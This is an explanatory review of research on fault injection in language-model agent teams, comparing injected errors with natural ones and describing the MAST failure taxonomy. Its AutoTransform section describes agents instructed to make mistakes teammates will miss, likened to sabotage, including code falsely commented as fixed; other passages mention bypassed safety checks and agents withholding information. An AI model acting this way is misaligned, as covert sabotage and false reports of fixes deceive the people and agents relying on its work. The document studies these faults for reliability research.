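# Whether Injected Random Faults Resemble the Errors Language-Model Agent Teams Make on Their Own

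## What would it mean for an injected fault to resemble a natural error?

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model, a system that generates text, decides what to do next, such as call a tool, run code, send a message or stop. An agent team is several such agents that exchange messages to complete one task. Some researchers study these teams' mistakes by inserting an error into a working team and measuring how much worse it performs, a method called fault injection. Others read the records of a team's ordinary runs and classify what went wrong.

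An injected fault can resemble a natural error in at least five senses, and it can meet one of them while badly failing another. This resemblance is the usual justification for taking a good result under fault injection as a sign that a team will also cope with its own mistakes. However, resembling natural errors in any of the five senses is not quite the same as predicting how well the team will handle them.

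### A planner, a coder and a tester

*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a fault-injection tool on a planner agent, which writes a short plan, and a coder agent, which turns the plan into an answer. Suppose we add a tester, and a car-rental firm asks the team for a function that counts the days to charge for a rental, including both the first and the last. The planner reads the request, writes a plan, and sends one copy to the coder and one to the tester. The coder writes the function. The tester writes tests from the plan, runs them, and sends the function back if one fails. The correct formula is `end - start + 1`, so a rental from 1 to 3 March lasts three days. An easy mistake is to write `end - start`, which gives two.

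The trace of such a run is its full record, including messages, tool calls and results. Seyedghorban and colleagues' tool organizes the trace as a tree in which the run contains phases, the phases contain agent steps, and each step contains its model calls and messages.

Dependability engineering, the study of how far one can justifiably trust a computer system, distinguishes between failures, errors and faults. Work on agents still draws on the definitions in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the established or supposed cause of an error. If the planner leaves out the rule about charging both days, the incomplete plan is an error, and whatever made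 the planner leave it out is the fault. A failure occurs only if the firm receives a function that undercharges its customers, which may never happen because the tester may object or the coder may add the missing day anyway.

Whether a fault counts as internal or external depends on where one draws the system boundary. When an error inside one component reaches a second, Avižienis and colleagues count the first component's failure as an external fault for the second. So a plan without the charging rule is an external fault for the coder, whether the planner omitted the rule or an experimenter removed it in transit. This equivalence is the best argument for injecting faults into messages, but it holds only for the coder at the moment it reads the plan, not for the team. If the rule was removed in transit, the planner's context still contains the correct plan, and the coder would recover the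 rule by asking. If the planner misread the task, it may just repeat the same wrong answer.

An injected fault is an error that an experimenter deliberately puts into a prompt, a message, a tool result or a message route. (Many of these are errors rather than faults by the 2004 definitions, but they are still called faults.) A natural error arises in a run without experimenter interference. It differs from what Avižienis and colleagues call a "natural fault", which is a hardware fault with a physical cause such as radiation. A failure mode is a named, recurring way in which a run goes wrong, such as a tester approving work without checking it against the request. MAST, the best-known list for agent teams, has 14 failure modes.

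An on-policy error is a natural error made by the same model whose response to it is being tested. If a model plays the coder, a wrong line from its own runs is on-policy, while a wrong line from another model's run is natural but not on-policy.

### Why anyone injects faults

Natural errors are awkward to use in experiments. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Messages Go Wrong* that many communication faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for on a live system. Agent teams fail often, but any particular error at a particular place is rare. If the planner drops the charging rule in one run out of fifty, an experimenter who wants a hundred such cases needs about 5,000 runs, or a hundred if they remove the rule by hand.

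The origin of a natural error also has to be inferred, whereas an experimenter chooses and records where to inject a fault. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model read the traces of 95 failed runs from six agent teams and find the earliest fault in each that led to the final failure. The median origin was 18% of the way through the run, and the visible symptom followed after a median gap of another 67% of the run. Humans had also labeled the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs, and in 37 of these the model placed the origin earlier than that mistake. Some of that disagreement is due to definitions, since the human label marks the step whose correction would have avoided the failure. Still, it means that there is more than one defensible way to say where a natural error happened.

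A natural error may also not recur when someone tries to reproduce it, because the same task unfolds differently from run to run. Seyedghorban and colleagues run a task once without interference and again with a fault injected at a chosen point. The two traces have the same structure, so the researchers can compare them step by step.

Random faults have no intent behind them because the experimenter draws them from a list or a probability distribution. The comparison with natural errors does not cover deliberate deception, in which an attacker or a planted agent picks the error in order to do harm. Avižienis and colleagues class such deception under malicious faults, and Zhou and colleagues also treat it separately.

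### Five senses of resemblance

**Kinds and proportions.** Sort all the errors by failure mode and the share of each mode gives a type mix. Suppose that, of the rental team's natural errors, 60% are dropped requirements, 30% are missing checks and 10% are wrong arithmetic, while an experimenter injects the same three kinds at 20%, 20% and 60%. The standard measure of the gap is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences:

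$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(|0.6-0.2| + |0.3-0.2| + |0.1-0.6|\right) = 0.5$$

On this measure, 0 would mean the two mixes are identical and 1 would mean they don't overlap. Experimenters often choose the injected mix themselves. For a benchmark of 550 synthetic failure scenarios, *AgentTrace* (2026) prescribes 30% logic errors, 20% communication failures, 20% data corruption, 16% missing validation and 14% role confusion. These percentages are generator settings, so there is no particular reason to expect a team's natural errors to match them.

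Two errors of the same kind can differ greatly in surface form. `end - start` and `end * start` are both wrong arithmetic, but a competent coder is unlikely to write the second, and multiplying two dates crashes at the first test. In *An Empirical Study of Injected versus Actual Interface Errors*, Lanzaro, Natella and colleagues (2014) put small artificial defects, modelled on field data, in the code of three software libraries and recorded the errors that reached the program using them. The defects corrupted more data than experimenters assume when they follow the common practice of flipping single bits or bytes, and when a library returned an error code, memory was nearly always corrupted too. Injecting only the wrong return value therefore omits the memory corruption that a defect in the code would usually cause as well. Similarly, a planner that misreads the charging rule may repeat the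 mistake in a formula, a worked example and a comment, while an injection changes only one phrase.

**Circumstances of occurrence.** A natural error arises from the context that precedes it, whereas an injected one usually conflicts with that context. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) describes an experiment that intercepts an agent's first tool call after the model writes it and before the system executes it, then changes one value, for example replacing London with Manchester. The agent can notice that it asked about London and got an answer about Manchester. An agent that had confused the two cities on its own would have no such mismatch to notice. In the rental team's case, the equivalent is deleting the `+ 1` after the coder has submitted the function. A careless coder would write the same wrong line, but this coder's context still contains the right one.

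An injected fault should also resemble a natural error in when it takes effect. In a 2011 doctoral thesis on fault injection in conventional software, Natella found that most of the faults injected into an air traffic control system took effect early in the execution, whereas real timing bugs appear only under an unusual combination of events. The injections left 35% of the system's states untested, and controlling when the faults took effect reduced that share to 5%.

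The same type of fault can also occur in different circumstances. In *SSCBench*, He, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran 1,191 executions with injected faults on customer-service tasks. In one type of fault, a tool reports that it has changed a flight reservation when it has not. In some runs the agent read the reservation back before relying on the report, in some it did so only afterwards, and in some it never did. Across the fault types, there were 44 runs in which the agent acted on the false information and evidence against it appeared at some point. The evidence appeared before the agent first used the affected fact in 17 of these runs, and later in the other 27. Only the 17 can support a claim that agents ignore contrary evidence.

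A fault injected into one agent's input may not reproduce a natural error that affects several agents. Suppose the planner omits the charging rule from the plan it sends to both the coder and the tester. The coder writes `end - start`, the tester expects two days for 1 to 3 March, and the test passes. If an experimenter instead cuts the rule from the coder's copy alone, the coder writes the same wrong function, but the tester has the correct plan and rejects it. Avižienis and colleagues call faults with a common cause related faults, and failures that come from indistinguishable errors common-mode failures. A safeguard that relies on agents making independent mistakes gives no protection against common-mode failures. If the same model plays both coder and tester, they might make the same mistake without a shared message.

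In this case, injecting a fault into only one copy makes the team look more fault-tolerant than it is. Injection can also make a system look less fault-tolerant than it is. Natella's system ran several replicas of a process side by side, and the injected faults hit every replica alike, whereas a real timing bug depends on scheduling and may affect only one.

**Response.** One can also ignore what the error looks like and compare what happens next. Software testers have a neat way of doing this. *Vulnerability Mimicking Mutants* (2023) compares an artificial fault with a real one by the tests that each causes to fail, using the Ochiai coefficient:

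$$\text{Ochiai}(P_1,P_2)=\frac{|F_1\cap F_2|}{\sqrt{|F_1|\times|F_2|}}$$

Here $F_1$ and $F_2$ are the sets of tests that fail on the two faulty versions of the program. Suppose four correct tests cover a same-day rental, a three-day rental, a rental across a month's end and a rental across New Year. `end - start` and `end - start + 2` both fail all four, so their coefficient is 1, even though the first undercharges and the second overcharges. A function that is wrong only for rentals across New Year fails one test, so its coefficient against `end - start` is $1/\sqrt{4 \times 1} = 0.5$.

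An injected fault does not necessarily resemble a real one in this sense. *IBIR* (2020) uses bug reports to choose what to inject, yet still produces many faults that behave little like the real bug. Natella's criterion also depends on how tests respond to a fault. Faults that remain in released software are ones the tests missed, so an injected fault that the tests consistently catch does not represent them well. Up to 72% of the faults from a leading injection technique were unrepresentative by that standard.

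For an agent team, the response includes whether tests fail, whether the tester objects, whether the coder then repairs the function or breaks something else, and whether the wrong function reaches the customer. Because runs vary, each of these is measured as a frequency over many runs.

### Resemblance is not prediction

Prediction concerns teams rather than single errors. The experimenter wants to know whether a team that does well under injected faults also does well under its natural ones, or at least whether several teams rank in the same order under both.

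Suppose the rental team comes in two versions, one whose tester sees only the plan and one whose tester also sees the firm's original request. Injecting `end - start` into the finished function copies the natural slip perfectly, but both testers catch it because the plan is correct, so the two versions look equally robust. They differ when the planner itself drops the charging rule, because only the tester with the original request can notice. Deleting the second half of the plan, including the charging rule, in both versions reveals this difference. The fault looks artificial, since no planner writes half a plan, but it tests the same safeguard as the planner's natural error. Software testing has a related notion, coupling, in which tests that catch artificial faults also catch real ones, whatever the two look like.

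Measurements on small single models, though not on teams, also show that artificial errors can resemble natural ones without predicting how a model handles them. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, trained models to notice and repair mistakes in worked four-digit multiplications. The training examples contained artificial errors, each followed by an admission of the mistake and the correct step. In 10,000 draws per case, the injector exactly reproduced between 95.3% and 99.0% of the natural errors, depending on the model. The trained gemma-3 model nevertheless recognised 83% of artificial errors and only 20% of natural ones. Qwen2.5's recognition fell less, from 100% to 78%, but its successful repairs fell from 99% to 40%.

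The natural errors here came from a sibling of each tested model, with the same base but error-free training examples, so they are very nearly, but not exactly, on-policy. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to context, because a model's own errors depend on what it has just written, while the injector chose its steps at random. On this account, the injected errors looked almost exactly like natural ones but occurred in different circumstances. More elaborate ways of choosing the steps did not improve correction, however, so the position of the errors is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

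## How do researchers put errors into agent teams?

Researchers can edit what an agent has written, change its instructions, or interfere with the model calls, tools and messages that connect it to the rest of the team. The method determines whether the faulty agent still has the right answer in its context and how many teammates receive the wrong one.

### Rewriting messages and rewriting roles

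Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared two methods in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*. AutoInject rewrites an agent's messages, and AutoTransform rewrites the agent's role description.

AutoInject intercepts a message after the faulty agent writes it and before any teammate reads it. It works in four steps:

1. It picks each of the faulty agent's messages with probability $P_m$, which is 1.0 by default.
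2. In a chosen message, it selects a share $P_e$ of the lines of code or sentences of text, 0.2 by default.
3. A language model receives the task description, the type of error wanted and a selected line, and writes a faulty version of that line.
4. The faulty line replaces the original, and the message goes on to its recipient.

Suppose the rental team's coder sends a ten-line function. Under its default settings, AutoInject corrupts two of the lines, one of which may now read `end - start`. If the tester objects and the coder sends a repaired function, AutoInject corrupts two lines of that as well. A coder that had misunderstood the charging rule might also fail twice, but it would probably make the same mistake both times, whereas the injected errors can appear in different places the second time. The team can still succeed because, in all six teams that Huang and colleagues tested, a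 different agent delivers the final result and can repair or discard the faulty work.

The experimenter also chooses between two types of error. In code, a syntactic error breaks the rules of the programming language, while a semantic error leaves a program that runs but does the wrong thing, such as a loop that starts at 1 instead of 0. Semantic errors are the default and do more harm. With GPT-3.5 as the underlying model, the six teams solved an average of 64.7% of programming problems without faults, 47.8% with syntactic errors and 39.2% with semantic errors. Syntactic errors barely affected Self-collaboration, a team that runs its code through an external compiler (76.2% to 75.6%), but semantic errors cut its score to 40.9%. In a sample of 80 errors that AutoInject put into code, 23 concerned indexing or ranges and 20 concerned calculations, so the off-by-one error in the rental example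 is fairly typical.

More corruption does not always do more damage. When AutoInject corrupted a fifth of the lines in a fifth of the faulty agent's messages, the teams solved 60.6% of the problems. Corrupting three fifths of the messages instead reduced this to 47.5%. With the share of messages kept at a fifth, the teams solved 53.1% of the problems when two fifths of the lines were corrupted and 53.8% when three fifths were. Huang and colleagues' explanation is that other agents notice a badly damaged message and ask for a new one. For the same reason, injected errors occasionally improved a team's final result.

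AutoTransform makes the agent itself produce the errors instead of altering its messages. A language model identifies the agent's task from its role description, lists ways of doing that task wrong without other agents noticing, and writes these into the role. The agent then makes errors in its own words, and its later messages can build on them. This avoids AutoInject's artificial mismatch between what the agent wrote and what its teammates read. But it is artificial in another way, because the agent's context now contains an instruction to make mistakes, which an agent that errs on its own doesn't have.

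Because AutoTransform's errors are meant to be hard to notice, they also resemble sabotage more than honest mistakes. In one example from Huang and colleagues, agents accepted code that was still wrong because a comment in it stated that a bug had been corrected. A confused coder might write such a comment sincerely, but AutoTransform selects for mistakes that teammates will miss, so it presumably produces more such mistakes than ordinary confusion would.

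AutoTransform also gives the experimenter little control over the error rate. When Huang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to put syntax errors in 20% of its lines, it put them in 1.6% on average. When they asked for 40%, it averaged 9.5%, with individual outputs ranging from 0% to 90%. So they used only AutoInject to study error rates and types.

The damage from AutoTransform depends on how well the model follows instructions. With GPT-3.5, AutoTransform lowered team scores by an average of 11.4 points on a 100-point scale, and AutoInject lowered them by 12.1. With the stronger GPT-4o, the average drops were 18.2 points for AutoTransform and 11.3 for AutoInject. Huang and colleagues attribute the larger AutoTransform drop to GPT-4o following instructions better, including instructions to act as a faulty agent. A team tested with AutoTransform can therefore look more fragile simply because its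 model is more capable.

### Which team structures lose least?

Huang and colleagues' best-known result is a ranking of team structures. They sorted six existing teams into three structures. In the linear teams (MetaGPT and Self-collaboration), agents pass work one way along a chain. In the flat teams (Camel and SPP), all agents talk to each other. In the hierarchical teams (MAD and AgentVerse), one agent sits above others that discuss the work among themselves.

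The tasks were 164 programming problems from the HumanEval benchmark, 50 arithmetic questions with hidden traps, 100 sentences to translate, and 80 comparisons of two chatbots' answers. Two of the teams worked only on the programming problems. In the main experiments, only one agent was faulty at a time, and its teammates were not warned. The faulty agent was always one that did the work rather than assigned it.

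Averaged over both injection methods and both models, the hierarchical teams lost 5.5 points, the flat teams 10.5 and the linear teams 23.7. The losses varied widely around these averages. The linear teams lost 17 points with GPT-3.5 under either method, but 37 with GPT-4o under AutoTransform. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o date from 2022 and 2024, and much stronger models have replaced them, so the sizes of these drops are now mostly of historical interest.

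The ranking might outlast the numbers, but it has only two teams per structure behind it. The individual results for programming with GPT-3.5, under AutoInject's default settings, are less tidy:

| Team | Structure | Without faults | With AutoInject | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | Linear | 50.0 | 26.8 | 23.2 |
| Self-collaboration | Linear | 76.2 | 40.9 | 35.3 |
| Camel | Flat | 62.2 | 29.3 | 32.9 |
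| SPP | Flat | 65.2 | 34.8 | 30.4 |
| MAD | Hierarchical | 62.2 | 53.7 | 8.5 |
| AgentVerse | Hierarchical | 72.6 | 49.4 | 23.2 |

AgentVerse and MetaGPT lost the same number of points, though AgentVerse started from a higher score, and the flat teams lost slightly more on average than the linear ones. Most of the hierarchical advantage here comes from MAD. When Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison with LLaMA-3.1-70B, the hierarchical structure again lost least under both methods, but whether the flat or linear structure lost more depended on the method.

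MAD has two debaters that answer the same question and a judge that decides between them. If AutoInject corrupts one debater, the judge still sees the other's answer. Huang and colleagues explain the resilience of the whole hierarchical group in much the same way, saying that the agent at the top sees several versions of the answer. This protection works only if the other debater is right, and two debaters running on the same model may make the same mistake.

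In a small follow-up, Huang and colleagues made two agents faulty at once. AgentVerse normally answered 28% of the arithmetic questions correctly. Its accuracy fell to 20% when the solver's messages were corrupted, 14% when the solver's and critic's were, and 12% when the solver's and planner's were. The last two results differ by only one question out of 50. AutoTransform gave a much clearer gap, with 14% for a faulty solver and critic and 2% for a faulty solver and planner. In Camel and MetaGPT, too, a faulty agent that assigned work did more harm than one that carried it out. The main ranking uses only faulty workers, so it leaves out the more damaging case of a faulty agent that assigns work.

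### Fifteen kinds of fault

Agent teams can also fail in ways that don't involve a wrong line in a message. *MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, February 2026), a fault-injection framework, defines 15 types of fault in seven classes. The list comes from a literature review of benchmarks, evaluations and studies of particular failures, so each type has some basis in reported problems. However, the list doesn't show how often each type occurs in the teams under test.

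Jia and colleagues inject the faults in three ways. Prompt modification changes an agent's standing instructions or the user's request before the run starts. Response rewriting intercepts and alters an agent's output, either with a fixed rule, such as deleting early messages, or with GPT-5-mini, which writes plausible errors. Message routing manipulation repeats or redirects messages without changing their content.

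They measure the result with a robustness score, the share of tasks solved without faults that the team still solves with fault $f$:

$$RS_f = \frac{N_{f,\text{success}}}{T_{\text{base}}}$$

Here $T_{\text{base}}$ is the number of tasks that the team solves without faults, and $N_{f,\text{success}}$ is how many of those it still solves under the fault. The score therefore covers only tasks that the team can solve without faults, which were 37.8% of the simulated shopping tasks for Camel with GPT-5 and 99% of the HumanEval problems for MetaGPT.

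Because the baseline here is a single run, this score can count ordinary variation as damage from the fault. Suppose a team solves a task 60% of the time. If the baseline run succeeds, the task enters $T_{\text{base}}$, but the next run would still fail 40% of the time without any fault, and the score would attribute that failure to the fault. A second fault-free run would show how much of the loss is ordinary variation. That variation probably matters little for MetaGPT with GPT-5 but could matter a good deal for Camel.

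The third team, Table-Critic, answers questions about tables. A generator proposes an answer, a judge checks it, and a refiner corrects it if the judge finds a problem. The ranges below cover results with GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, which newer models have since surpassed.

| Fault class | What the experimenters inject | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Two conflicting roles for one agent, or an order to trust another agent blindly | MetaGPT 0–31.7% |
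| Instruction | A contradictory or vague task | MetaGPT at most 13.7%; Table-Critic 16.7–40.5% |
| Planning | A plan that cannot be carried out, for example because it needs a nonexistent tool | MetaGPT 43.8–55.9%; Table-Critic above 89% |
| Reasoning | A plausible false fact or invented step | MetaGPT 23.3–45.3% |
| Memory | Missing information that later steps need | Camel about 67%; MetaGPT above 90% |
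| Action | A wrong tool, or wrong or malformed arguments | Above 90% for most argument errors |
| Communication | Duplicated, looped or misdirected messages | MetaGPT above 93% |

Scores near zero on vague tasks partly reflect missing information rather than poor error handling. To create a vague task, the injector might replace "Sort by revenue descending" with "Organize the data appropriately". No team can reliably recover the original request from that, however well its agents check each other, unless it can ask the user. Some of the agents recognized that the task was vague but had no way to ask.

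The high communication scores reflect good engineering, but they don't show whether an agent would notice a wrong plan. MetaGPT's ordinary program code removes duplicate messages and delivers to each agent only the messages meant for its role, so the injected faults hardly reach the language models. Jia and colleagues could test these faults only in MetaGPT, because the other two teams have no comparable messaging component.

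Jia and colleagues' most surprising result comes from the blind-trust fault in Table-Critic. They told the judge to accept the generator's output without checking it, then planted errors in the generator's reasoning. The team scored 6.3% with GPT-5 and 70.6% with the weaker DeepSeek-V3. They say this happened because GPT-5 followed the order not to check, while DeepSeek-V3 often ignored it and caught the errors. A high robustness score in this test therefore mainly reflects disobedience. A developer's careless prompt could have a similar effect, but the result does not show that GPT-5 is worse at spotting errors when told to look for them. GPT-4o's larger losses under AutoTransform have much the same explanation.

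### Faults in model calls, tools and messages

Runtime injectors interfere with a team from outside while it works. They mostly imitate problems in the surrounding software, such as a slow server, rather than mistakes in an agent's reasoning.

AgentChaos, which Tan, Sun and colleagues published in 2026, alters the responses that agents receive from a language-model provider. Its six basic faults are server errors, timeouts, empty responses, truncated responses, garbled characters and responses in the wrong format. Each can affect text or a tool call, and can occur once, on the first three calls, on every call, or with a 30% chance on each call. Combined faults and faults at fixed positions bring the total to 65 configurations.

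On HumanEval with Claude Sonnet 4.5, MapCoder, a team that passes work from a planner to a coder to a debugger, lost an average of 48.6 points, while three other teams lost between 18.5 and 24.2. MapCoder also lost the most with the other three models, but EvoMAC, which lost the least with Claude Sonnet 4.5, lost the second most with the others. The developers conclude that a team's design determines its robustness, and they describe the ranking as identical across all four models, although their figures support this only for MapCoder's position.

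Truncated responses caused the largest losses. Teams can retry after an obvious fault such as a server error, but a truncated response may look complete, so the next agent builds on it. Automatic diagnosis methods identified truncation only 4.3% of the time. The position of a fault also mattered, and in pipeline teams a single early fault injected by AgentChaos lowered the success rate by up to 84 points.

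The similarly named AgentChaosBench is a separate project that tests fault diagnosis rather than robustness. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) injected ten faults, including slow tools, corrupted tool results, misdirected requests and bypassed safety checks, into five agent teams. They collected 250 faulty traces and 25 fault-free ones, removed the labels, and asked language models what had gone wrong. The best model ranked the right fault first in 24.8% of the faulty traces, compared with about 9% for random guessing. It identified both the fault and its location in 22% of the cases that had a location.

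Zhang and colleagues distinguish an injected runtime fault from an "intrinsic reasoning error", and they designed the benchmark to contain only injected faults. They compared each faulty trace with a fault-free run on the same input to check that the injection had the intended effect. This makes their labels unusually trustworthy, but the labels cover only faults imposed on the agents, not mistakes the agents make on their own.

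Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, tested single tool-using agents rather than teams, but his protocol is the closest of these to random faults. Before each tool call, the injector randomly selects whether a fault occurs and which one. In the medium setting, 17.5% of calls receive a fault, divided by preset weights among timeouts, rate limits (a refusal because of too many requests), partial responses, changed data formats and outdated data. Agents passed 98.75% of runs with timeouts alone and 93.75% with rate limits alone. Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most harm, but with 80 runs per fault type, the difference is four runs.

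Some injected faults slow a team down instead of making it less accurate. Seyedghorban and colleagues used their tracing tool to delay one model call or one message by a second in ChatDev, a team of agents that writes software. Delaying a call lengthened the run by a mean of 48 seconds and a median of about 14, while delaying a message lengthened it by a mean of 59 seconds and a median of about 7. A few very long runs evidently raised the means, and some of the increase beyond the injected second may be ordinary variation between runs.

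In the largest of these experiments, published in October 2026, Zhou and colleagues studied communication faults in more than 29,000 runs on 100 tasks, with three team structures and three models. They dropped, delayed, truncated or altered messages between agents, or replaced them with old ones, and left the agents' reasoning and tools untouched. Of the 15,882 faults that reached their target in the trace, 80.2% ended in a failed task.

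That is far below MetaGPT's score of above 93%, although both experiments inject "communication faults". In Jia and colleagues' experiment, messages arrive too often or reach the wrong agent, but their content is intact. Zhou and colleagues' faults can remove or change information that the next agent needs. Their scoring is also stricter, because some tasks require the final answer to rest on properly delivered evidence. One run counted as a failure even though its answer matched the expected one, because a message lacked three required pieces of evidence.

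Of the failures with complete records, 20.7% gave no immediate sign of trouble. The share was 76.2% for messages that arrived with part of their content missing.

The 80.2% includes tasks that would have failed anyway, so Zhou and colleagues also calculate the loss among faulted runs whose matching fault-free run succeeded. It was about 97% in sequential and hierarchical teams, and between 37% and 62% in flat teams, depending on the model. Across all faulted runs, flat teams succeeded 53.0% of the time, compared with 3.3% for sequential teams and 3.2% for hierarchical ones.

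The hierarchical structure came first in Huang and colleagues' ranking but last in this one, though the two studies use the same labels for different designs. Zhou and colleagues' hierarchical team has one supervisor and one worker, so it has no second opinion. Their flat team is a chain with an extra route that carries the worker's evidence directly to the final decision-maker. In both experiments, the best-performing structure still let an undamaged version of the information reach the agent that decides, which seems to matter much more than what the structure is called.

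The extra route helped only if the fault occurred after the worker had produced its evidence. For earlier faults, the flat team's advantage was below 0.7 percentage points. This limit matters for natural errors, because a worker that misreads a web page sends the same wrong evidence down both routes.

Results also depend on whether a fault persists. In a follow-up, Zhou and colleagues gave a sequential team a safeguard that checks the evidence and requests it again if anything is missing or inconsistent, along with protection against lost and duplicated requests. The team succeeded in all 18 runs when only the first delivery was corrupt, but in none when the same fault also corrupted the replacement.

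### What each protocol takes for granted

Most of these protocols start with a working team and add one source of error. An exception is MAS-FIRE's use of contradictory or vague tasks, which affect every agent that reads them. A persistent fault in AgentChaos can also affect the whole team, but it simulates something like a broken connection rather than a shared misunderstanding.

The protocols also differ in whether they require the team to have succeeded without the fault. Jia and colleagues' robustness score requires this, and so does Aegis, which injects errors into successful runs, according to Seyedghorban and colleagues. This requirement makes it easier to attribute a failure to the fault, but it also excludes the tasks the team finds hardest, where its natural errors are probably most common.

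| Protocol | How many agents are faulty? | Are the faults independent? | Where do they strike? | Do they persist? | Must the run otherwise succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoInject (Huang and colleagues) | One; two in a follow-up | Separate random choice for each message | A worker's outgoing messages | Yes by default, in every message | No; compares average scores |
| AutoTransform (Huang and colleagues) | One; two in a follow-up | No; one altered role drives all the errors | An agent's role description | Yes, though the agent may forget to err | No; compares average scores |
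| MAS-FIRE (Jia and colleagues) | Usually one; all agents for a faulty task | One fault type at a time; a faulty task is a common cause | Prompts, outputs or message routes | Altered prompts last all run; other faults strike at set points | Yes, in one fault-free run |
| AgentChaos | Any agent whose model call is hit | Separate chance per call in the intermittent setting; not in the persistent one | Responses from the model provider | Once, in a burst, intermittently or always | No; compares success rates |
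| AgentChaosBench (Zhang and colleagues) | None; the fault is in the surroundings | One fault type per run | Tools, model calls, safety checks or requests between agents | Depends on the fault | No; pairs each run with a fault-free one |
| ReliabilityBench (Gupta) | None; one agent with faulty tools | Separate random draw for each tool call | Tool results | Usually temporary | No; compares pass rates |
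| Communication faults (Zhou and colleagues) | None; the fault is in a message | One fault per run in the main study | Requests, observations or evidence in transit | Once; repeated in a follow-up | Only for the loss relative to fault-free runs |

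## What errors do agent teams make on their own?

The failure modes in MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy) come from traces of working teams, not from a literature review as MAS-FIRE's fault types do.

### Building MAST

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, began with 150 traces from five existing agent teams. ChatDev and MetaGPT write programs, HyperAgent works on existing software, AppWorld's agents operate simulated everyday apps, and AG2's agents solve maths problems. The traces averaged over 15,000 lines, and six experts each spent more than 20 hours on them. Working without a preset list of failures, the experts noted whatever went wrong, compared each note with earlier ones, and stopped when they found nothing new in further traces.

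Three annotators then checked whether different people would apply the resulting labels in the same way. They used Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 0 means that annotators agree no more than chance would predict, and 1 means that they always agree. Correcting for chance matters because most failure modes are absent from most traces, so two careless annotators who nearly always answered "absent" would nearly always agree.

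In the paper's first version, from March 2025, Cemri and colleagues report that agreement between annotators (kappa) was only 0.24 on the first five traces. The annotators rewrote, merged and split the modes, then reached 0.92 and 0.84 on two new sets of five traces. The paper's main agreement figure, 0.88, is the average of these two rounds. An even earlier workshop version, *Why Do Multiagent Systems Fail?*, had 18 modes in four categories instead of 14 in three. People can therefore learn to apply the final definitions consistently, but a different group of experts might well have divided the same failures differently.

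Cemri and colleagues used OpenAI's o1 to label the larger dataset. The model receives a trace, the definitions of the modes and some examples, and marks each mode as present or absent. On about ten traces that humans had also labelled, o1 agreed with the humans on 94% of decisions (kappa 0.77), which implies that chance alone would have produced about 74% agreement. It found 77% of the modes that the humans had marked, and about one in six of the modes it marked were ones the humans had not.

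The October 2025 version of the paper covers 1,642 traces from seven teams, adding two general-purpose assistants, OpenManus and Magentic-One, to the original five. Human annotators reached a kappa of 0.79 on traces from the two new teams without changing the definitions, which is good evidence that the failure modes are not specific to the original five.

### The 14 modes and the two tallies

Cemri and colleagues have published two sets of percentages. Each figure below is a share of all the labels, not a share of runs.

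| Failure mode | What happens | October 2025, 1,642 traces | March 2025, 151 traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design, total | | 44.2% | 37.2% |
| Disobeying the task specification | The work breaks a stated requirement | 11.8% | 15.2% |
| Disobeying the role specification | An agent acts outside its assigned role | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| Step repetition | An agent redoes work that is already finished | 15.7% | 11.5% |
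| Loss of conversation history | An agent forgets recent messages and returns to an earlier state | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| Unaware of termination conditions | The agents do not recognize when they should stop | 12.4% | 6.5% |
| Inter-agent misalignment, total | | 32.3% | 31.4% |
| Conversation reset | A dialogue starts again for no good reason | 2.2% | 5.5% |
| Failing to ask for clarification | An agent acts on unclear information instead of asking | 6.8% | 2.1% |
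| Task derailment | The work drifts away from the task | 7.4% | 5.5% |
| Information withholding | An agent does not pass on something that others need | 0.8% | 6.0% |
| Ignoring another agent's input | An agent disregards what a teammate told it | 1.9% | 4.7% |
| Reasoning–action mismatch | An agent reasons its way to one action and takes another | 13.2% | 7.6% |
| Task verification, total | | 23.5% | 31.4% |
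| Premature termination | The team stops before the work is complete | 6.2% | 8.6% |
| No or incomplete verification | Nobody checks the result, or the check leaves something out | 8.2% | 9.2% |
| Incorrect verification | Somebody checks the result but does not check it properly | 9.1% | 13.6% |

The first version of the paper called the system design category "specification and system design". In the misalignment category, "misalignment" means that agents fail to coordinate, not that a model has goals its developers did not intend. The name is still misleading, because the category's largest failure mode is a mismatch between one agent's reasoning and its own action. Without that mode, the misalignment category's October share would be 19.1%.

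The March tally covers 151 traces from the original five teams, and o1 labelled most of them. The percentages fit a total of 382 labels, or about 2.5 per trace. The October version reprints these older figures in a diagram of its method without a note that they come from the smaller set, so the paper contains two different sets of frequencies for the modes.

The total variation distance between the two tallies is about 0.23. That is a sizeable gap given that they share a taxonomy and largely the same annotator, and much of it probably comes from the choice of traces. AG2, MetaGPT and ChatDev supply 83% of the 1,642 October traces. AppWorld supplies only 30 of those, but about a fifth of the March set. Neither collection is a random sample of the agent teams that people use.

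### A phone agent that leaves out the username format

Cemri and colleagues illustrate information withholding with a trace from AppWorld. A supervisor agent holds the user's personal details and gives instructions to other agents, each of which operates one app. The part that matters goes as follows:

1. The supervisor tells the phone agent to log in with the user's email address and password.
2. The phone agent opens the app's documentation, which defines the username as the account's phone number.
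3. The phone agent tries the email address anyway, and the app rejects it.
4. The phone agent tells the supervisor that the login details are wrong and asks for the correct ones. It does not mention that the app wants a phone number.

The supervisor does not ask what the app requires, the logins keep failing, and the task fails. The supervisor can look up the user's contact details, so one more sentence from the phone agent would probably have prevented the failure.

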